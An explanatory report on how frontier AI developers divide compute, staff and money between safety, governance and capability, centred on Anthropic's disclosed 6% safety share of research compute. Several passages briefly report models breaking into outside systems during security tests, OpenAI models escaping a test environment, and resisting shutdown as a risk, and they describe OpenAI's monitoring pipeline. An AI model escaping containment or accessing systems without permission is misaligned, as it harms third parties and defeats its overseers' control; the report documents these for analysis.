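# How AI companies divide resources between safety, governance and capability development

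## What AI developers spend, and on what

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) divide computing power, skilled staff and money among three activities: making their models more capable, running them for customers, and keeping them from doing harm. This division is a business decision, but it has also become a public question because executives at several of the companies now warn about the risks of the technology they are building.

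Most of the argument concerns the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit that tracks the industry, covers five of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they are billed for the computing power they use. Google and Meta own most of their chips and allot some to their AI laboratories, and outsiders know much less about those allotments. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million chips, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

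Compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, is the largest expense by a wide margin. It is measured in chip time or in money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Epoch calls the estimate somewhat speculative because it relies on press reports of the company's projections. The compute estimate was close to Anthropic's own figure of $7.3 billion for compute and infrastructure that year, which Mint reported from the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing.

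Staff numbers are small compared with these sums. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Over the previous year, headcount had grown by about 170% and revenue by about 1,200%. The company has also started using compute for some work it used to pay staff to do. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026.

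Hiring staff and buying compute both take time, even for a company with money to spend. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, but its customers still wanted more computing power than it had.

### Three uses of the same chips

Capability research aims to make models do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Its best-known part is the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that this run accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute spending in 2024, and for 22.6% and 12.3% at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models the companies never released. These estimates are highly uncertain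 and cover only three companies, but they suggest that a safety team that wants chips competes mostly with other people's experiments.

Safety research is meant to produce knowledge that makes models less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend. Much safety research is experimental and runs on the same hardware as other R&D. Testing whether a monitoring method can catch a deceptive model, for example, may require training such a model, running it many times and running the monitor over the results. The estimates by Epoch AI and by Denain and Wu do not separate spending on safety research from other R&D spending.

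Inference means running finished models to answer customers' requests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. The corresponding figures for Anthropic in 2025 are $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion. R&D therefore took roughly 74% of OpenAI's compute budget and 60% of Anthropic's. These percentages don't show a trend because they come from different companies in different years.

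These uses compete because a chip that is serving customers cannot run an experiment at the same time, and a company cannot quickly get more chips. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter of 2026, customer demand exceeded what it had booked, and it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. A summary of work by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to serve tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) is growing by a factor of three to four a year, and demand by a factor of about ten. The Indian Express reported that around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use. While demand exceeds supply,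 a company that uses chip time for research of any kind gives up the revenue from selling that time.

Serving customers does not always take chips away from research. Cloud companies run some of the chips that serve a developer's models, using them for their own customers, and the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. Epoch AI estimates that they made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Customer revenue also pays for the next round of chips, so serving customers this year may leave more chips for research later. Weak demand can also free chips for research. Anthropic must pay for much of its booked capacity whether or not it uses it, so if demand fell short, using the spare chips for research would cost little extra.

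### The scale of the spending

The largest published figures are for capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and the chips inside them. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four biggest spenders expected at the end of October 2026 to spend $720–740 billion over the year: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The Financial Times counted $207 billion for the same quarter, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Almost all of the difference is in the Amazon figure, in which Fitzgerald includes finance leases.

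Comparing safety budgets with this total would be a mistake, because much of the hardware does not serve frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google rents out a large part of its chips, and Meta uses many of its own to choose posts and advertisements. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the capital also goes to leases, power contracts and upkeep. Adding the developers' bills to the total would count some spending twice. When Amazon buys a chip and rents it to Anthropic, the chip appears in both Amazon's capital expenditure and Anthropic's running costs.

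The developers' own accounts are a better guide. Anthropic filed publicly for its listing on 26 October 2026, and the press accounts of that filing and its later amendment give these figures:

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Expense as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 201% |
| January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.95 billion | 55% |
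| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | nearly $10 billion | a little under 60% |

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the expense for the latest quarter and puts that expense at $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within twelve months.

OpenAI's spending is less well documented. The company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025. Leaked accounts, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites secondhand, put its 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion.

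### What safety and governance work is for

The harms range from crimes that a model makes easier to the loss of human control over AI. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, according to Mint, that AI could help someone make a new biological weapon, upset the balance between states, or outgrow people's capacity to understand or control it. Someone who makes a weapon this way is misusing a model that works as designed, whereas in the last case the model itself acts against its makers' intentions, for instance by resisting shutdown. The worst outcomes, human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, are called existential risks. Anthropic told investors that the damage from a catastrophic incident might be too large for it to insure.

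Smaller failures have already happened. Four Anthropic models got into other organisations' real computer systems without permission during security tests. The Indian Express reports that one early model gained administrator access, collected credentials and read a person's private information. Anthropic blamed a test environment that a third party had wrongly left open to the internet, and found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight. If that account is right, the cause was carelessness, which better procedures could prevent without any advance in alignment.

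Developers also pay for safeguards on models in use, such as monitoring and filters against misuse. Anthropic screens every action of its internal agents before they carry it out, and in August 2026 this screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Screening is a running cost that rises with use, whereas research is meant to produce knowledge that a company can reuse.

Governance work means setting, checking and enforcing rules for AI, inside or outside a company. It includes policy research, audits and public regulation. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) treats it as a separate goal from research, with one heading on solving the technical problems of AI safety and another on making safety "a universal practice backstopped by law". Most governance work takes people's time and little compute, so compute figures will leave out nearly all of it.

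### Level, trend and adequacy

People who argue about safety spending often conflate three questions that need different evidence: what the share is, whether it is rising, and whether it is enough.

A safety share measures the level of safety resources as a fraction of a stated total, and it can't be interpreted without knowing that total. Suppose that Anthropic had spent $200 million on compute for safety research in 2025 (an invented figure). By Epoch AI's estimates of its other costs, that would have been 4.9% of R&D compute, 2.9% of all compute and 2.1% of all expenses. A critic and a defender of the company could each choose a correctly calculated percentage that suited them. The share also depends on the type of resource. Anthropic has put the safety share of its AI research compute at about 6% in one week of July 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) includes the company's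 caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training does. Safety's share of Anthropic's staff could be quite different.

Tracking the trend in safety spending requires at least two measurements made in the same way, and a choice between following the amount and following the share. In this industry the two can easily move in opposite directions. Anthropic's annualised compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about ninety times its compute spending in 2023. If its safety budget had grown thirtyfold over the same period, that budget would have fallen to about a third of its former size relative to compute spending.

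Whether a company devotes enough resources to safety depends on how severe and likely the harms are, how much additional money, staff or compute would reduce them, and what the company would have to give up. A small share might be enough if the useful experiments need few resources, while a large and rising share might fall short if capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's understanding of them.

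### From 2020 to the calls for a slowdown

The question of how to divide resources between safety, governance and capability took roughly its present form around 2020. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that language models' errors fell along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size increased. A laboratory could now roughly predict how much capability it would gain from using more chips, which made it easier to see what it gave up by using them for anything else. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and presented it as a company that put safety first.

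The debate over how AI companies should divide their resources began to include specific numbers in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time. In July, OpenAI promised one alignment programme a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. In October, a group of academics that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton proposed that developers spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use.

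By 2026 the debate had shifted from how companies divided their resources towards how fast they should develop AI. In June, as The Decoder reported, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research could keep up. Such a slowdown would change the division of resources by holding back capability research, even if safety budgets did not grow. In July over a thousand employees of frontier companies, including some senior executives, signed a statement warning of "a real risk" that capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed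 the request.

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, President Donald Trump responded by dismissing fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejecting new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also urged a slower pace, but he and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that the companies would manage the technology safely on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favoured independent evaluators and advisers. Five days after the essay, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which included figures on how it allocates its compute. The company said it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated on a slower pace.

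## What counts as safety or governance spending

Anthropic has published a figure for the share of its research compute that goes to safety. Soni reports that the company counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason. Another company could count the same projects as safety work and report a larger share. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges developers lack a standard method for such measurements.

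A narrow definition of safety spending covers only research meant to prevent severe harm. A broad definition adds security, safeguards on working models, evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), legal compliance and policy staff.

The narrow definition suits people who want to know whether understanding is keeping up with capability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses it in an economic model of a single AI company, where safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers every later risk. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) go further and would count only research goals whose progress can be measured separately from general gains in capability, because they worry that developers will otherwise present ordinary progress as safety work.

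The broad definition suits people who want to know what it costs to develop and run a model responsibly, because research that takes five years to produce results will not stop a model from breaking into a computer system this week. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring, alignment and security as three safeguards that reinforce one another, and only some of that work is research. Developers also have an interest in the broad definition because it gives a larger figure, though Anthropic's cautious counting rule shows that companies don't always choose the larger figure.

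Press reports often do not make the distinction. Soni describes Anthropic's figures as the share of research compute that went to safety work, while Ghaffary describes them as the share of computing resources that went to "safety monitoring". The narrow definition excludes monitoring, so a reader of Ghaffary's account could mistake a figure about research for a running cost.

### Training on human feedback

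Training models on human feedback is some of the most common work and the hardest to classify, because it improves both safety and capability. A developer asks people to compare a model's answers, trains a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well. The adjusted model is less likely to insult a user or explain how to make a weapon, and it is also better at following instructions, an ability customers pay for.

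Ren and colleagues describe the arguments for and against counting training on human preferences as safety work. Supporters say that a powerful system could take a request too literally and do something its users never wanted, and that making a system easy to direct is different from making it more capable. Critics reply that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to please them amounts to training it to be smarter. They add that "human values" in practice means preferences about code completion and summaries.

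A developer would do most of this training for commercial reasons alone, which is a good argument for leaving it out of a narrow count. Some of it has a clearer safety purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was improving its reward models (which score answers during training) to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, and training its models to be more honest about their own actions. An accountant could try to count only the extra cost of this work, but a single training run may serve both commercial and safety purposes, and the company would have to decide how to divide the cost between them.

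Economists call a side benefit a spillover, which here means a gain in capability from safety research or a gain in safety from capability research. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, which would be a spillover from capability to safety. Spillover from safety to capability lowers the net cost of safety research for a company because it also improves the company's product. It can also make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, so the same spending protects the public less. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by fixing a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability.

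### The safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues tried to measure part of this overlap by examining how closely scores on common safety benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) follow a model's general capability. They call it "safetywashing" when capability gains are presented as safety progress.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's score on it as its capability score. Finally, they arranged all the safety scores so that higher meant safer, ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well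 the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they have no relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
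| Hard science questions, used to study supervision of stronger models | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Giving answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts written to get round a model's refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

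For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Correlations with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 models, were mostly similar. A developer could therefore improve many "safety" scores just by training a larger model. That model would also tend to flatter users more and contain more knowledge about weapons, so the overall risk might not fall.

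The choice of metric can matter as much as the property being tested. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that its correlation with accuracy was 0.96 when they measured it with the Brier score, a common metric, but 0.20 when they used a metric that isolates calibration error. The Brier score includes a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right, so an accurate model does well on it even if its confidence is poorly judged.

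The study also describes how work gets labelled as safety research. People tend to accept anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety work. Companies want to look responsible, especially under public pressure, and researchers want to appeal to funders. A safety budget that adds up the costs of teams with "safety" in their names would include work labelled for these reasons.

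But the correlations alone aren't enough to classify a budget. They describe how scores vary across finished models, and a research project may use a benchmark without trying to raise the score. GPQA, for example, was meant for experiments in which people supervise a system that knows more than they do. A team could learn a great deal about supervision from its questions without making the model more capable.

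A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the study authors' own summary, argued that a high correlation may also partly reflect safety work, because newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more of it. The commenter added that someone could lower a correlation by choosing models with particular safety measures. One of the authors agreed that the correlations don't show cause and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding safety problems that will persist as models grow. That is a reasonable use, but a much weaker one than deciding which projects count as safety research.

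Later studies have tested the link on different benchmarks and newer models, without repeating the original analysis. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' inclination towards unsafe behaviour and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. It measured capability by Chatbot Arena ranking, which is based on users' votes. Ren and colleagues had instead treated that ranking as an alignment benchmark and counted it as a measure of safety.

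*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks models to judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard test of general knowledge when models got credit for recognising both safe and unsafe records, and 0.16 when they got credit only for recognising safe ones. The paper also compared a combined knowledge score with behaviour in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. More knowledgeable models behaved somewhat worse among the first 21 models (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation was weaker in a larger group of 40 (−0.16), and the difference could be due to chance.

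The studies support Ren and colleagues' advice to report how closely any new safety benchmark tracks capability. They do not support a general rule that safety scores measure capability, because the relationship between the two depends on the metric and the models. Wang and colleagues also found that models from different companies differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. This suggests that safety does not come only from making models more capable, although their data cannot show what the companies did differently.

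### Security and monitoring

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Securing the weights therefore protects the public, but it also protects an expensive asset, so a company with no interest in safety would still do it. This security counts under the broad definition but not the narrow one. A fairer measure might count only the protection a company buys beyond what its commercial interest requires, but outsiders would struggle to work out how much that is.

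Security can also protect other people from the model. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and from one another. It said this came at "great cost" and delayed frontier research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives experts' estimates that the compute for investigating the break-in alone cost $4 million to $15 million. If a company counts such investigations as safety work, its safety spending will rise whenever it has an accident.

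OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine what the model did and, where available, its reasoning. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In a rare disclosure, OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between kinds of work.

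OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, not to the company's total compute. In August 2026 the company required the new monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations that gave tools to models at or above the level of one called Sol. For Astra, a more capable model that it had not yet released, the requirement covered all use with tools. If the monitored inference took up a tenth of a company's compute, a 20% overhead would equal 2% of its total. OpenAI did not publish how much of its compute the monitored inference used, so its actual share can't be calculated. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it would not bill customers for the cost.

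Monitoring belongs in a broad count of safety spending because it can stop harm. A narrow count should include only the research involved, such as designing the detector and studying the cases it catches, because most monitoring is a running cost. Monitoring also takes people's time. Business Today reports that Anthropic's system sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

### Legal compliance and lobbying

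Companies also employ people to meet legal requirements and to influence future ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act. It overlaps with the company's own Preparedness Framework for severe risks, which in some situations goes beyond the law, so one evaluation could serve both documents. Counting that evaluation is reasonable in a measure of total protection but misleading in a measure of what the company does voluntarily.

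Lobbying is harder to classify because a company can spend the same money arguing for stricter rules or against them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports state laws that require developers to publish their safety practices, and argues that governments now need to do more than demand transparency. This fits the usual meaning of governance work, but it may also help the company. An analysis from Fudan University notes that Anthropic called for developers to slow or pause frontier research days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock-market listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The analysis says some observers therefore linked the company's safety advocacy to its share offering.

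That timing doesn't show that the advocacy was insincere or the proposed rules bad. A company can profit from a law that also makes the public safer, and a sincere campaign can produce a useless law. Outsiders rarely have the evidence to sort lobbying by motive, and sorting it by position would require agreement on which laws reduce risk. Listing policy staff separately, with the positions they argued for, is more honest than adding their salaries to a safety total.

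### Safe Superintelligence

All of the spending at Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is hard to classify as either safety or capability development. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024, and it says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". A superintelligence is an AI system that surpasses human intellectual abilities across a wide range of tasks. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a report in The Economist that puts SSI's total funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia.

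An analyst could count all of the money SSI has raised as safety funding, because safety is part of the only product the company intends to make, or none of it, because the company is trying to build a more capable system than any that exists. The sum is large enough to distort any estimate for the whole field. It is more than 80% of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total spending in 2025, although SSI raised the money over about two years and most of it may be unspent.

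CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia* reports that SSI had released neither research nor a product, so there is no published work that might help settle the matter. The company's descriptions of its plan are consistent with both readings. Singh reports that it intends to keep safety ahead of capabilities, whereas StorageNewsletter's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* describes the two as advancing "in tandem". Whichever it pursues, SSI's compute is due to grow about tenfold under the partnership that NVIDIA (2026) announced in July.

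SSI shows why a company's stated purpose is a poor basis for classifying its spending. OpenAI and Anthropic also say they want to build safe and beneficial AI, and nobody counts their entire budgets as safety spending. Until SSI discloses how it divides its work, an estimate of safety funding should exclude its $8 billion from the total and list it as unclassified.

### Denominators and relabelling

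Even with an agreed definition, the safety share depends on which total it is measured against. Gan's model starts with a lab that puts 45% of its compute into serving customers, 50% into capability research and 5% into safety research. Safety research therefore gets 5% of all compute, but 9.1% (5/55) of research compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers.

Suppose the lab relabels 5 units of capability work as safety work. The researchers run the same experiments on the same chips and produce the same models, but the reported safety share doubles on either denominator. The table compares this relabeling with two changes that would give safety research more compute.

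| What the lab does | Customers | Capability | Safety | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 45 | 50 | 5 | 5% | 9.1% |
| Relabels 5 units of capability work | 45 | 45 | 10 | 10% | 18.2% |
| Moves 5 units from capability to safety research | 45 | 45 | 10 | 10% | 18.2% |
| Moves 5 units from customers to safety research | 40 | 50 | 10 | 10% | 16.7% |

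A company that relabels capability research as safety research publishes the same figures as one that actually moves resources from capability research to safety. When safety is measured as a share of research compute, relabelling raises that share more than moving the same amount of compute from serving customers to safety research, because the move also increases total research compute.

A broader definition can also raise safety's share. If the original lab used 10 of its 50 capability units for inference that it had to monitor, and monitoring added 20% overhead, it would need 2 more units. If the lab took those from the rest of its capability budget, counting monitoring as safety would put the share at 7% of all compute, although safety research would still have only 5 units.

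Outside inspectors would catch some of these changes more easily than others. Gan cites research showing that inspectors can detect and measure compute, and that cloud companies can see whether a job is training a model or serving customers. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, because the two can use the same chips and methods. An inspector would need to know what the experiments were for and what they found, especially if a law set a quota and gave companies a reason to relabel their research.

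## How much the leading developers put into safety now

The most direct evidence about current safety spending is Anthropic's estimate of its own compute use, published in September 2026. The company's share prospectus adds some financial detail, and outsiders have counted safety staff at four developers and research publications at three. Each source uses a different total, and most contain more information about Anthropic than about its competitors.

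### Anthropic's compute estimate

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. The safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

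The total covers only research and development, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute must be lower, unless the company also uses a lot of compute for safety when serving customers. The estimate probably leaves out most governance work, as well as the filters that check customers' requests, because those run as part of serving customers.

Anthropic cautiously counted work as capability when it was evenly balanced between safety and capability, but that rule only affects ties. A project that helped safety slightly more than capability could still have counted entirely as safety, and someone at the company had to judge which projects those were. Ren and colleagues' stricter definition might give a smaller share for safety.

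A single week is a short sample for a company whose compute use is uneven. Large training runs count as capability research, and they use compute only while they last. Suppose a lab's safety experiments use 6 units of compute every week and its other research uses 74, so safety's share is 7.5%. A large training run that adds 20 units would lower the share to 6% without any change in the safety work. If the lab instead measured 6% in a week without such a run, when its other research used 94 units, the same run would lower the share to 5%. A reading of 6% could therefore be below or above the lab's usual share.

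The company also chose the week, and published the result two months later. The estimate is already dated, because some staff and compute moved to safety work after July. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Further measurements would show whether that week was typical.

No outsider has yet confirmed the figure. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". The total is easier to verify than the part labelled safety. Anthropic says it will give evaluators from several independent organisations access to its internal systems and data, and that they will monitor measurements such as this one. They could check which compute is labelled safety as well as the total.

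### What the 12% measures

Anthropic published a second figure of about 12% for the same week, and press accounts disagree about what it measures. Soni, Mint and Infobae interpret it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI carried out. Ghaffary gives a range of 6% to 12% "depending on the type of research being done", which fits that reading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), published five weeks later, interprets 12% as the share of all AI research compute that went to AI-driven research.

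These readings differ a lot. Suppose Anthropic used 100 units of compute for research that week, of which 6 went to safety. If the first reading is right and AI-driven research used 25 units, then 3 of those went to safety. The other 3 units of safety work came from the remaining 75, where safety's share was only 4%. On EconoTimes' reading, AI-driven research used 12 of the 100 units, and the figure doesn't show how much of that went to safety.

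The first reading has more support, though reporters working quickly from the same announcement could have made the same mistake. EconoTimes' version is still conceivable. The outlet reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents as one possible way to slow development, and a company proposing such a limit would have a reason to publish that share.

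Anthropic's other measurements don't show which reading is correct. On the first reading, AI-driven research used at most half of the research compute, because 12% of anything over half would exceed the 6% total. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the company's research work in August, so "AI-driven" would have to mean something narrower, such as the 26% of work that Claude led. Either reading is possible under that definition, because research can take up a different share of the compute than of the work.

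If the first reading is correct, it would be wrong to conclude that AI agents favour safety research. Large training runs use a great deal of compute, and if Anthropic classed most of them as directed by people, they would lower safety's share of the compute outside AI-driven research. The 6% figure is the better one to use because every account except Ghaffary's, which is looser, gives the same description of what it measures.

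### What the prospectus discloses

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public version of its prospectus, gives investors the company's accounts and the risks it sees. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the risk factors fill more than 90 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from people misusing AI systems or giving them too much autonomy.

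An earlier draft of Anthropic's IPO prospectus gave no total for safety spending, according to press accounts. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports a single combined expense for compute and infrastructure, which covers both research and customer service.

How Anthropic manages its hardware may partly explain this. Gan quotes the company describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it directs among research, model development, serving customers and internal use. That list has no separate category for safety research. A company that moves chips between uses from day to day would need records of each job to work out how much it spent on safety. But Anthropic's July estimate shows that it can produce such a breakdown when it wants to.

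The filing does include a figure for one commitment related to governance. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with governments on studying economic changes and their effects on society. This could count as governance work under a broad definition, but it concerns economic disruption rather than loss of control over AI. Nobody can add the money to an annual safety budget without knowing how many years it covers.

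The filing has left readers with different impressions. Hindustan Times emphasises how alarming its warnings are for a share offering. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read it closely for his newsletter, thezvi, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve itself, coupled with a claim that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals. Both readers can be right, because a company has good legal reasons to list every possible catastrophe and good financial reasons not to dwell on how much revenue it might give up to prevent one.

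The share structure affects who decides that amount. Mowshowitz explains that the founders together control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. Outside shareholders could not outvote them, whether they wanted less safety research or more. A separate trust elects most of the board, but he thinks its purpose is good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Investors who buy the shares will therefore depend heavily on the founders' judgement about safety.

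### An illustration in dollars

Anthropic's percentage and its accounts together give a rough idea of the sums involved, but they leave out how much of the compute expense goes to research. Gan states that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending was for something other than serving paying customers. He quotes Anthropic's filing elsewhere in the paper, which suggests that the lab is Anthropic.

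If that applies to the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute and infrastructure expense, or about $2.4 billion, on serving paying customers. The remainder, at least 73%, may include free users, internal use and idle chips as well as research. Epoch AI estimates that 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. The two figures cover different periods and divide the spending differently, so the gap does not necessarily mean that research's share has grown.

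Taking all of the 73% as research and 6% of that as safety gives:

$8.95 billion × 0.73 × 0.06 ≈ $0.39 billion

That is 4.4% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the six months, and 2.4% of its revenue. The calculation treats all non-customer compute as research, and it applies one week's data to a half-year that ended on 30 June, although the week fell outside that period. It also assumes that an hour of chip time costs the same whatever the chip is doing, and that infrastructure costs divide in the same way as compute.

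Changing the assumptions one at a time shows how much each matters. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI may develop, provides a useful alternative set of figures. The paper proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use compute and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. Its hypothetical sample disclosure gives 64% to capability research, 4% to other research and 19% to customers, with 7% idle and 4% running safeguard classifiers (small models that check for misuse). In this example, about a seventh of the compute that does not serve customers is not used for research either.

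| Assumption | Safety compute, January–June 2026 | Share of compute and infrastructure expense |
|---|---|---|
| All non-customer compute (73%) is research, and safety gets 6% of it | $0.39 billion | 4.4% |
| A seventh of non-customer compute is idle or runs classifiers | $0.34 billion | 3.8% |
| Research takes 60% of compute, as in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 | $0.32 billion | 3.6% |
| Safety usually gets 5% of research compute | $0.33 billion | 3.7% |
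| Safety usually gets 7.5% of research compute | $0.49 billion | 5.5% |

All these results are between $0.3 billion and $0.5 billion, so no single one of these changes affects the illustration much. A different definition of safety would affect it much more, because it could move entire teams' work into or out of the total.

The amount spent on safety can also rise quickly while its share stays the same. At the same percentages, Anthropic's larger expense in the third quarter of 2026 would include about $0.44 billion for safety, a monthly rate more than twice that of the first half. Most of that increase would come from the company's growth and would not require a decision to give safety a higher priority.

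### Counts of safety staff

Outsiders can compile staff counts, which include people whom compute figures leave out. Glass.ai, a data company, counted 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four developers in March 2026, or at most 3.4%. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373, nearly a third.

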